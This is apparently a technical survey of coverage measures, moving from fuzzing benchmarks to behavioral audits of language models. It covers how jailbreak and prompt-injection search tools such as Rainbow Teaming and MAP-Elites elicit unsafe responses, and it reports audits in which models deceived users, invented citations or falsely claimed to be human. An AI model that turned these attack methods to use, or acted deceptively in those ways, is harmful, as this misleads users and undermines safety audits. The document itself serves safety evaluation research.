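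HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, caused a different problem. Its test setup occasionally simulates a memory shortage, following a fixed pseudorandom sequence that advances with every memory request. Whether an input reaches the error-handling code therefore depends on which inputs ran before it. FuzzBench replays a fuzzer's saved inputs in a new order, so it can count code the fuzzer never reached or miss code it did reach. When Holl and colleagues restarted the program before each input, the same saved inputs gave very different coverage totals.

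HarfBuzz also relies heavily on templates, a C++ feature that lets a programmer write a function once and have the compiler make several versions of it for different types of data. FuzzBench counts these versions as one function. Counting each separately raises the number of branches from 17,228 to 32,658 and changes the leading fuzzer from LibAFL to AFL++.

Despite the change of leader, the two fuzzers were practically tied under the separate count, with AFL++ covering a median of 21,044 branches and LibAFL 21,042.5. The finding is a reason to distrust small leads in coverage, but not large ones. At that stage, Holl and colleagues had studied only three of FuzzBench's 23 benchmarks, none of them among the programs in the 2022 study, and planned to test the rest.

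Split-half reliability does not detect errors that always favor the same fuzzer. Such errors would raise that fuzzer's rank in both halves and make the rankings look more consistent.

A bug in the program can also inflate coverage. Firmware, the software built into devices, often lacks the protections that stop an ordinary program after a memory error. In a firmware example from *FirmReBugger* (2026), a fuzzer triggers a bug that overwrites the address of the next instruction, and the program jumps to code that no normal input could reach. The fuzzer's coverage looks excellent, but much of it comes from that one bug.

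### Programs that change from day to day

All the comparisons so far used a fixed version of each program. OSS-Fuzz fuzzes projects while their developers are still changing them, usually in short daily sessions. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.12 million of these sessions in 878 projects. They describe the relationship between coverage and the rate of finding bugs as unclear, even though coverage is central to these fuzzers.

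Bugs turned up most often at the start. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second found one in 20%. By the 26th session, the rate was below 5%, and after that it stayed at around 2%, even after thousands of sessions.

Across all projects, median coverage rose steadily with the number of sessions, with a correlation of 0.96, but within individual projects the median correlation between sessions and coverage was practically zero (0.006). In some projects coverage fell. The encryption library Mbed TLS had a correlation of −0.99 because its developers kept adding code while the number of lines the fuzzer executed hardly changed, so the percentage of code covered went down.

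Shirai and colleagues then looked at how coverage changed in sessions that found a bug and in sessions that did not:

| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 52% | 21% |
| Stayed the same | 21% | 61% |
| Fell | 28% | 18% |

By these figures, the odds of finding a bug are about seven times higher when coverage rises than when it stays the same, and about 4.5 times higher when it falls. The idea that new coverage leads to new bugs could explain the first increase but not the second.

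Changes to the code could explain both. A new feature may introduce bugs, and it may raise or lower coverage depending on whether the fuzzer reaches the new code. Shirai and colleagues suspect that large code changes caused many of the drops in coverage, and they cite earlier work that traced 77% of bugs found by fuzzing to recent changes. They could match only 5,465 of the 49,470 bug reports to coverage data for the same version of the program, and these may not be typical of the rest. To separate the effect of coverage from that of new code, one would have to compare sessions with similar amounts of changed code, but where the fuzzer had reached different shares of it.

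## Measuring the variety of scenarios, topics and behaviors in an audit

Unlike code, a model's behavior doesn't come with a list of branches, so an auditor has to write down the coverage units before counting anything. The units can be types of harm, the clauses of a written specification, or the combinations of features that a scenario can have, and listing them doesn't require access to the target's internals. Auditors can also skip the list and calculate how much the scenarios differ from each other.

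### What the auditor asked and what the target did

Suppose the target in the manic-episode scenario declines to support the user's plans and suggests calling a doctor. The audit has tried this situation but has not produced the unwanted behavior. Whether the situation is "covered" depends on whether the auditor counts situations tried or unwanted behaviors produced.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, define both. They tested models that grade steps of reasoning, but the definitions fit any audit. Divide the possible tests into M cells. If the auditor ran at least one valid test in V of them and found a failure in F of them, then:

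asked coverage = V / M

elicited coverage = F / M

Asked coverage is closer to code coverage, which counts a branch as covered once a test runs it, whether or not anything fails. Elicited coverage is more like a count of distinct bugs. It depends on the target as well as the audit, and would be zero for a model without faults, however thorough the audit. Published "coverage" figures can measure either one.

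### Lists of categories

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measure coverage over a grid of safety policies and languages. For each cell, a language model writes prompts meant to make the target break the policy. With P policies and L languages:

coverage = (1 / PL) × Σ [x(p, l) > N]

Here x(p, l) is the number of successful prompts for policy p in language l, and the bracket is 1 if that number exceeds the threshold N and 0 if not. A successful prompt does not count if its wording is too similar to an earlier success. The grid has 112 cells, one for each combination of 14 policies and eight languages. The standard budget is 10,000 prompts per cell with a threshold of 1,000, so a cell counts as covered only if more than 10% of the prompts succeed.

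*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six threat categories and counts a category as covered if at least one prompt succeeds, meaning that its score passes a threshold. If 50 of 10,000 prompts succeed, the category is covered by this rule but not by the 10% rule. The 10% rule identifies failures that are easy to provoke, so an auditor looking for rare failures would want the looser rule.

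Both formulas measure elicited coverage, so the result changes with the target model. When Hu and colleagues ran the same English prompts on several models, the prompts covered 64% of the policies on Llama 3.1 and 79% on Qwen 2.5. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage can mean either a better search or a less safe target.

Fourteen policies make a coarse list, so they also group the successful prompts for each policy by meaning and count the groups as topics. They then fine-tuned the prompt-writing model in different ways:

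| Prompt-writing model | Policies covered | Topics per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64% | 196 |
| Fine-tuned on successful prompts | 93% | 182 |
| Same, but with near-duplicates removed | 86% | 346 |

Fine-tuning on successful prompts greatly increased the number of policies covered but slightly reduced the number of topics. Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of policies by one and nearly doubled the number of topics. An auditor who reported only the number of policies would choose the model with the least varied prompts.

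*AutoPI*, the prompt injection study whose inequality appeared earlier, counts a technique as covered if at least one attempt using it succeeded. It labels techniques from the text of the successful attempt, not from the instructions given to the model that wrote it. A model asked for one technique may produce another, so labels based on the instructions could be wrong.

The taxonomy behind these labels has three levels, and the percentage covered depends on which one is reported. In the same experiment, the tool covered all 6 classes (100%), 31 of 34 techniques (91%) and 78 of 132 sub-techniques (59%). Two of its three rivals also covered all six classes, so class coverage did not distinguish the tool from those two.

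At the middle level, the best rival tool covered 22 techniques. Coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* also compares the tools at 98 successes each, where its lead shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5 (22.9 against 20.4). Another rival, which broke about twice as many scenarios in the full experiment, averaged only 16.5 techniques.

The comparison could also be circular, because the tool writes its attempts using the same taxonomy that is used to grade them. As a check, the study measured, without the taxonomy, how much the successful texts differed from one another. By this measure, the tool led on scenarios where a standard opening attempt failed. Over all scenarios, one competitor matched it on one version of the measure and outscored it on another, so part of the tool's advantage depends on how variety is measured.

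Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, the same tool covered only 9 of the 34 techniques. It broke 6 of the 97 scenarios, which left few successes to label. The tool had tried the whole taxonomy, so the low coverage doesn't indicate a narrow search.

Asked coverage is more useful for finding gaps in a set of tests. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks from 932 studies into a grid of four targets and six techniques, then checked which of the 24 cells three main benchmarks test. Together, the benchmarks covered at most six cells, or 25%. HarmBench tested four, two of them only partly, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both tested the other two. None tested attacks that disrupt a service, which make up a whole row of the grid.

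The 25% figure is less exact than it looks. One of the six cells is a combination for which the survey lists no attack. When a second model relabeled 200 attacks, it assigned only 80.5% of them to their original cells. Each cell also adds the same amount to coverage, although one contains 125 types of attack and another contains only one. Iyer and colleagues note that other ways of dividing the attacks are possible, and any of them would change the percentage.

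### Clauses of a written specification

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. An auditor can split such a document into separate requirements and test each one:

specification coverage = requirements tested / all requirements

Testers have done this with Claude's constitution, a document of about 30,000 words in which Anthropic sets out how its models should act. They divided it into 205 tenets and had Petri build a scenario for each, with up to 30 turns of conversation. Coverage was close to 100% for every model by design, but violation rates varied widely. The testers confirmed violations in 4 of 205 transcripts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 30 of 200 for the older Sonnet 4.

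Full coverage here meant roughly one conversation per tenet. If a model breaks a tenet in 10% of the conversations where it applies, there is a 90% chance that a single one won't show the problem. The testers also ran a different search tool on the most important tenets and found violations that Petri had missed, mostly invented data and citations.

How to divide a specification into tenets is also a choice. "Do not deceive the user" could be one requirement or 20, and it applies in nearly every conversation. Aviation engineers found that requirements coverage cannot reveal behavior nobody thought to mention, and a specification has the same weakness.

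Many of the remaining failures arose where two clauses conflicted. Under the constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but should also give considerable weight to the instructions of the business that deploys it. When a business gave the model a human name and backstory, the model sometimes insisted it was a person. A test of either clause alone could miss this. Testing every pair of 205 tenets separately would take 20,910 tests, although most pairs would never conflict.

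### Combinations of factors

Software testers can cover pairs with far fewer tests. They describe each test by a few factors, such as operating system and browser, and choose tests that each cover many pairs.

Suppose an audit looks for dishonesty in an assistant and varies five factors with four values each: the workplace, the user's role, the tool the assistant can use, the pressure the user applies, and the number of turns. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible scenarios. The 16 below are enough to include every pair of values:

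| Workplace | Client | Employee | Manager | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | email, deadline, 1 turn | files, pleading, 30 turns | payments, threats, 5 turns | web, flattery, 15 turns |
| Bank | files, flattery, 5 turns | email, threats, 15 turns | web, pleading, 1 turn | payments, deadline, 30 turns |
| School | payments, pleading, 15 turns | web, deadline, 5 turns | email, flattery, 30 turns | files, threats, 1 turn |
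| Shop | web, threats, 30 turns | payments, flattery, 1 turn | files, deadline, 15 turns | email, pleading, 5 turns |

There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors, and each gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160. Each scenario contains ten pairs, so covering all 160 takes at least 16 scenarios. This set of 16 covers each pair exactly once. For example, threats and payments occur together only in the hospital manager's scenario.

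Testers call such a set a covering array. In the notation of IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, CA(N; t, k, v) has N tests and k factors with v values each, and it contains every combination of values for any t factors. The table is a CA(16; 2, 5, 4). Finding the smallest array is computationally hard in general, but standard tools find small ones and can exclude impossible combinations.

The related measure, t-way coverage, is the fraction of possible combinations of t values that occur in the tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, apply it to any set of tests, including those not designed to cover combinations. An auditor could therefore use it to grade an existing library of seeds. Sixteen scenarios drawn at random from the 1,024 would cover about 64% of the pairs on average.

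The percentage covered depends on t. The table covers 100% of the pairs, 25% of the 640 combinations of three values, and 1.6% of the complete scenarios. A failure that requires three particular values therefore has a one in four chance of appearing in the 16 scenarios. The crash in the receipt function required three particular values.

How much this matters depends on how many factors failures usually involve. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40% of a web server's failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Testing all pairs of values would have created the conditions for about 70% of the failures. A language model's behavior may depend on more factors at once than conventional software's does, including small changes of wording that no tester would list as a factor.

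Chip designers use a similar measure called functional coverage. They specify which values and combinations of values the tests should produce, and a simulator records which ones occur by reading the chip's signals directly. In an audit, a person or a judge model has to read the transcript to check that an intended condition occurred, such as the user making a threat. Even then, the measure shows only that the auditor set up the conditions, and a model that behaves well once under those conditions may behave badly the next time.

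### Distances between texts

An auditor can also measure variety without choosing categories or factors. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which usually means the texts have little in common.

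The simplest measure is the average distance between all pairs of texts. For n texts with vectors x₁ to xₙ:

mean pairwise distance = average of 1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how well AI agents handle private information, uses the equivalent average of the similarities. Its 160 scenarios form 12,720 pairs with a mean similarity of 0.42. The mean was 0.66 for pairs from the same sector and 0.39 for pairs from different sectors, which the paper presents as evidence that the sectors differ. But the embedded text included the sector's name, which would by itself make scenarios from the same sector somewhat more similar.

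An average can also hide repetition. The table compares it with the Vendi score on five sets of four scenarios:

| Four scenarios | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one scenario | 0 | 1 |
| Three copies and one unrelated scenario | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two copies each of two unrelated scenarios | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four different scenarios, every pair with similarity 1/3 | 0.67 | 3.46 |
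| Four unrelated scenarios | 1 | 4 |

The third and fourth sets have the same average distance, although half of the third set is redundant. The Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different scenarios, distinguishes them. It ranges from 1 for identical texts to n for n unrelated ones.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it with a table K of the similarities between all pairs, including each text with itself. If every text has equal weight, the calculation divides K by n and takes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result, which are numbers that add up to 1:

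Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

When the texts are copies of a few unrelated scenarios, each nonzero eigenvalue is the share of texts that copy one scenario. The third set has two eigenvalues of 1/2, so its score is 2. The fourth set has eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so its score is √12, or about 3.46.

Once an audit covers several topics, adding more also barely raises the average distance. The average is about 1 − 1/k for a large audit divided equally among k unrelated topics. Going from 10 topics to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98, while the Vendi score rises from 10 to 50.

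Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one respect: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread among them, or how different the topics were. They checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on these sentences than on artificial data, and they advise, "Do not use Mean Pairwise Distance." The average correlation between a measure's ranking and the true order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network.

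No measure did well on all three properties with real text, and the results changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected the number of topics and their balance poorly with one model but reasonably well with another. An embedding model trained to detect writing style could not measure variety of meaning at all. Su and colleagues used single sentences, so the rankings may differ for audit transcripts, which can run to dozens of turns.

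None of these scores measures how much of the target's possible conduct an audit covered. A hundred unrelated trivia questions would get a Vendi score near 100 without testing for any misconduct. The scores also depend on which text is embedded, since the seeds reflect what the auditor planned and the replies reflect what the target did. A model that politely refuses everything will give very similar replies to very different scenarios.

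An auditor can add a denominator by comparing the texts with a reference collection. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) measures the share of a set of human responses that a model reaches with a fixed number of samples. A response counts as reached if at least one sample is close enough to it. The models tested reached roughly half as much Harry Potter fan fiction as human writers did. An auditor could similarly use a collection of real incidents and report the share that resemble a scenario in the audit. The comparison would show which known incidents the audit had missed, but not which future incidents it would miss.

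### Archives that keep the best example per cell

All the measures so far can serve as coverage scores. For language models, the closest counterpart to coverage feedback comes from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced as a general search method. It works with a grid of cells, called an archive:

1. Pick a saved example from the archive.
2. Make a changed copy.
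3. Try the copy and score the result.
4. Find the cell to which the copy belongs.
5. Save the copy if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the example already there.

Like AFL, MAP-Elites saves any example that reaches new coverage. It also replaces an old example when it finds a better one in the same cell, much as AFL does in its favored set. In an audit, the better example is the one that provokes worse behavior.

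*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this to prompts that provoke unsafe responses. Its grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten prompt styles. The method chooses a cell, usually one whose current prompt is weak, then has a language model rewrite a saved prompt to fit that cell. A judge model compares the target's responses to the new prompt and the old one. It repeats the comparison several times with the order of the responses swapped, so that one erratic verdict is less likely to decide which prompt stays.

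Choosing the cell in advance stops the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories and avoids using a classifier, which could make mistakes. However, each prompt then keeps the label that the method requested, even if the prompt does not fit it. One of the two success measures partly corrects for this by counting a success only if the response violates the cell's risk category.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 saved prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that ignored saved prompts and one that varied each prompt only within its own cell. Both did worse, much as AFL did on GNU patch without feedback. This is good evidence that saved examples from one category help the search in others, though the comparison covers only one target model.

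A filled cell does not necessarily contain a failure. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used a grid of 625 cells based on how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority it claims. They gave MAP-Elites 15,000 queries per target and scored the worst harm in each response from 0 to 1. A cell counted as a failure if its score exceeded 0.5, and the total adds up the scores of all filled cells:

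| Target | Cells filled | Cells with a failure | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 213.2 |

The study calls the share of filled cells "behavioral coverage", but the cells describe the prompts, so it measures how wide a range of prompts the search covered. It was highest for the model with no failures. The total of the cells' scores is a standard measure for these archives, meant to combine coverage with quality. GPT-5-Mini has a higher total than GPT-OSS-20B here, because its hundreds of moderate scores add up to more than the scores from GPT-OSS-20B's 146 failures and some harmless cells.

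A search method that fills more cells does not always find more failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, another search method filled 395 cells and found failures in 73, while MAP-Elites filled 227 and found failures in 146. On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites had the higher number on both measures. Similarly, a fuzzer with more coverage can find fewer faults on a particular target.

Near-complete coverage can still miss the worst failure. Shihab and Afrin demonstrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells in which they knew how severe the worst failure in every cell was, on a scale up to 1. As MAP-Elites reached more cells, they reduced the severity in those cells to 0.02, as if a developer had almost completely fixed the problems:

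| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

At 96%, the average severity over the whole grid can be at most about 0.04, yet the worst cell is still at 0.62. Coverage can limit the average and the share of bad cells, but Shihab and Afrin prove that no percentage below 100% can by itself limit the worst case. A limit on the worst case also requires knowing how far any possible test is from the nearest one tried, and how quickly severity can change over that distance:

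worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

Here ε is the worst severity among the tests tried, r is the greatest distance from any possible test to the nearest tried one, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. On a small artificial grid, a researcher can calculate r and L. In conversations, changing one word can turn a refusal into compliance, so L may be too large for the limit to be useful. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure r or L for conversations.

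The cases within a real cell also differ, so finding a mild failure there doesn't show that the cell contains nothing worse. Making the cells smaller reduces this problem but increases their number. With ten values per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) identifies this growth as the main drawback of MAP-Elites. *RainbowPlus* (2025) instead keeps the cells large and saves several prompts in each.

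A small pilot applied a similar search to Petri's seed instructions. It changed and recombined seeds, ran audits with them and scored the transcripts. It rewarded seeds that provoked unwanted behavior, gave extra credit for behaviors that few earlier seeds had produced, and steered new seeds toward behaviors not yet seen. Unlike the grids of prompts, this search used feedback from the target's behavior. Four of 15 evolved seeds produced serious deception in Kimi K2 Instruct, compared with 5 of 15 written by people.

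Fifteen seeds on each side are too few to show which source is better. The pilot also had no version without the rewards for new behaviors, so it cannot show whether they helped. A larger experiment with that comparison would take a lot of time and computation, because each new seed requires a conversation between several language models. AFL can try thousands of inputs on a fast program in the time one such conversation takes.

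## Measuring coverage inside the model

The measures so far use only the text of the auditor's messages and the target's replies. A developer who has the target's weights can also record what happens inside it. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron computes a number, its activation, for every input. If activations reflect how a model handles an input, auditors could derive coverage units from them instead of inventing a list.

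### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* introduced the first measure of this kind. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test. The table shows invented activations for a layer of four neurons:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

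With a threshold of 0.5, input A covers neuron 1 and input B covers neuron 2, so coverage is 50%. Input C adds no coverage, although it is the first to activate both neurons. Test 2 of the receipt function added no branch coverage for the same reason. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the weakest of the common criteria for code.

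Measured coverage also depends on the threshold. The same three inputs cover 75% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 25% at 0.8. Branch coverage needs no threshold because a program either takes a branch or doesn't, but nothing about the network determines how active a neuron must be to count as covered.

*DeepXplore* also used neuron coverage as feedback. It took several networks trained for the same task and altered inputs to make the networks disagree and to activate new neurons. Disagreement served as the oracle. Because a network is a smooth function, *DeepXplore* could calculate which small changes to an input would help, whereas AFL finds them by trial and error. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, including one in which a self-driving system steered into a guard rail. This is weak evidence that coverage helps find errors, because the search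 also pursued disagreement directly.

On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full standard set of test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can be enough to cover nearly 100%, with errors still left to find. High neuron coverage therefore doesn't show that a test set was chosen carefully.

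### Finer criteria and distances

Researchers responded by defining smaller or rarer units. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) lists many of them. The next table applies four criteria to the toy layer, assuming that every neuron stayed between 0 and 0.8 on the training data:

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC), threshold 0.5 | Every neuron above the threshold | 2 of 4 |
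| k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), k = 2 | Both halves of every neuron's training range | 6 of 8 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | Every neuron above its training maximum | 1 of 4 |
| Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC), k = 1 | Every neuron as the most active in its layer | 2 of 4 |

Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is like SNAC but also counts activations below the training minimum. Both increase when inputs push neurons outside the range seen in training, whereas KMNC measures how much of that range the inputs cover.

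Other criteria count relationships between neurons. DeepCover adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion. It looks for two inputs between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign and a neuron in the next layer also changes sign. Such a pair shows that the first neuron can affect the second on its own. Counting every on-off pattern in a layer fails for the same reason as path coverage, because there are too many to test. Four neurons have 16 possible patterns, and 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰.

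TensorFuzz, built by Odena and Goodfellow, measures coverage by distance instead of counting units. It treats the activations for an input as a point in space and saves the input if the point is farther than a set limit from every point saved so far. In the toy layer, input C is 0.57 from A and 0.55 from B, so with a limit of 0.5, TensorFuzz would save it even though it activates no new neuron. An input with activations of 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 would be only 0.1 from C, so TensorFuzz would discard it. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), TensorFuzz also varies recently saved inputs more often, because they are more likely to lead to further coverage.

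TensorFuzz can use distances as feedback, since they show whether an input is new. But it has no total to divide by, so it can't turn them into a score such as "80% tested".

The best-known criticism of neuron coverage came in 2020 from Harel-Canada and colleagues. They modified existing adversarial attack methods to reward higher neuron coverage. In the resulting tests, higher coverage came with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias toward particular outputs. The researchers concluded that increasing neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal when generating tests. Strange images that no user would submit can activate more neurons in an image classifier, but its failures on those images may not matter.

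### Seven criteria on language models

Most of this research used image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Antidote or Placebo?*. Their main results cover BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which range from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models for tasks such as sorting news by topic or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The seven criteria had 11 settings in total, giving 33 configurations across the three models.

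The two newer criteria in the study are NLC and CC. NLC measures how widely the activations in a layer spread and how they vary together. Its variant, NLC+, ignores inputs that would lower the result. CC estimates how many of the connections between neurons a test set reveals.

The first experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that the model still got right, which they call noise, or 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong. In their example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question does not change the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" does.

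The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed in decoder-only models, the family that includes Llama and most chatbots:

| Criterion | Added by noise | Added by errors |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| CC | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The noise column shows that almost any new text produces most of the 22-point gain, so the gain is not strong evidence that coverage detects errors. NC is an exception here, since errors added twice as much as noise did, but in the other two types of model the two gains were nearly equal.

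Ren and colleagues report the average advantage of errors over noise as 0.32% in one place and 0.28% in another, and averaging their published gains gives about 0.23 percentage points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because noise alone added about 4.6 points on average. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so errors do affect the activations, but too weakly for an auditor to rely on.

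Adding 5,000 misclassified texts lowered NLC for every model and type of attack, because the new texts resembled the old ones and reduced the overall spread. This conflicts with Weyuker's axiom that adding tests should never make an adequate set inadequate. NLC+ mostly avoids such drops, but its result depends on the order of the tests.

### Variety is easier to detect than errors

The same criteria were much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets, each made up of a small sample of those texts and many slightly altered copies. One set was as large as the original, and the other was larger. Coverage should be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller set of copies. It followed this order in 26 of the 33 configurations. With Llama-2, for instance, NBC was 45% for the original texts, 36% for the larger set of copies and 26%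 for the smaller one. On translation and summarization, the order was right in 18 of 22 configurations.

Most of the seven failures on classification came from NLC, NLC+ or low NC thresholds. BERT had 100% neuron coverage on all three sets at a threshold of 0.25, which left no differences to detect.

Coverage also reflected the mix of categories. As expected, 5,000 texts from two categories produced higher coverage than 5,000 from one, which produced higher coverage than 2,500 from one, in 30 of 33 configurations. BERT's neuron coverage at the highest threshold, for example, was 83%, 68% and 59% respectively.

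These criteria measure more than the number of tests, since a larger set of near-copies covered less than a smaller set of different texts. But the differences between the sets were large, and an auditor rarely needs activations to notice that most of the scenarios are copies. Measures based on text might have detected the same differences with less computation, though the study did not compare them. The models had also learned to separate the categories used, which probably made those categories easy to see in the activations.

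### Coverage as feedback for altering text

In the last experiment, Ren and colleagues built a fuzzer for text. It started with 1,000 texts and altered them by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. When it used coverage feedback, it also saved altered texts that increased coverage and altered them again.

| Feedback | Misclassified, of 10,000 altered texts |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
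| NC | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the share of misclassified texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, which means the fuzzer found 29% more errors. With NC alone, it found only 1% more. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 4.56 percentage points, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of the results.

Even the 29% may overstate the benefit of coverage. The fuzzer with feedback could alter a text several times, while the one without feedback apparently worked only from the original texts. A sentence changed three times is more likely to confuse a model than one changed once, whatever its coverage. Saving altered texts at random for further changes would have separated the effect of coverage from the effect of repeated changes.

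Feedback also takes time. Measuring NC took about 97 seconds in this experiment and measuring all three took 265, but Ren and colleagues don't report how long the fuzzer took without feedback. At the rate it found errors, that fuzzer would need about 2,900 more texts to find the missing 456. If it could produce and check those texts in the time spent measuring coverage, feedback would have no advantage.

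The study's results apply only loosely to behavioral audits. Its errors came from typos and synonyms rather than deception or sycophancy, and the models are small by current standards. The study also averaged activations over all the words of a text, which could hide a single dangerous sentence in a 30-turn conversation.

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) is closer to an audit because it studies coverage using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The noise experiment suggests that jailbreaks could activate different neurons from ordinary questions whether or not they work, since they often contain long role-play instructions or odd formatting. To connect coverage with failure, a researcher would have to compare jailbreaks that succeed with similar ones that fail.

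### Features in place of neurons

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so covering it is weak evidence of what a test exercised. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations to find more meaningful units. It represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands or millions. Many of these features each respond to one recognizable pattern, such as mentions of watermelon.

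In a typical SAE, the model's activations x are multiplied by a table of learned numbers W. Replacing negative results with zero gives the feature activations z, and multiplying z by the same table turned on its side gives a reconstruction x̂ of the original. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. A larger λ means fewer active features.

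Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use these features to measure the variety of training data. A text activates a feature if the feature exceeds a threshold on at least one word or word fragment, so a single sentence in a long text is enough. A language model first selects the features that are relevant to a task. Then:

Feature Activation Coverage = relevant features active in the new data / relevant features active in a reference collection

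If the reference texts activate 200 relevant features and the new data activate 150 of them, coverage is 75%. (An auditor would have to count only features that also appear in the reference collection, since the published formula could otherwise exceed 100%.)

For each of the 50 missing features, Li and colleagues had a language model write candidate texts from a description of the feature, and kept those that activated it strongly. Training on 2,000 such texts improved a model's ability to follow instructions about as much as training on 300,000 texts from an earlier method. An auditor could use the same procedure to fill gaps in a set of scenarios.

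Feature Activation Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the performance of models after training. This is a strong result about training data, but it isn't evidence that covering more features finds more faults. A training example can be useful because it teaches the model something it lacked, but an audit scenario finds a fault only if the model misbehaves in it. A set of scenarios could activate every feature related to deception, for example by asking the model to summarize novels about con artists, without giving it a reason to deceive anyone.

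To test how well feature coverage works for auditing, a researcher could assemble many equal-sized sets of scenarios with different coverage, run them all on one model and count the distinct failures from each. This would parallel the experiments on test suites. The Li study includes no such experiment.

### How quickly prompts cover the features

*Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) measures what share of an SAE's features a growing set of prompts activates. The prompts were drawn at random from a pool of nearly a million covering 660 language tasks. For several SAEs on the first layer of a model, coverage passed 99% after about 8,000 or 16,000 prompts (the paper gives the number as "2^14 ≈ 8K", but 2¹⁴ is 16,384). SAEs on deeper layers had lower coverage with the same number of prompts.

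Prompts probably cover most first-layer features quickly, because many of these features respond to particular words that any varied collection of text will contain. The prompts don't have to test for misconduct to do this, so even 99% coverage of first-layer features would be a poor measure of an audit. Deeper features are more likely to represent the situation a conversation describes, but they are harder to cover.

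The percentage also depends heavily on the SAE. Joshi and colleagues report these values for their reference prompts:

| Model | Features in the SAE | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 16,000 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 32,000 | 72% |
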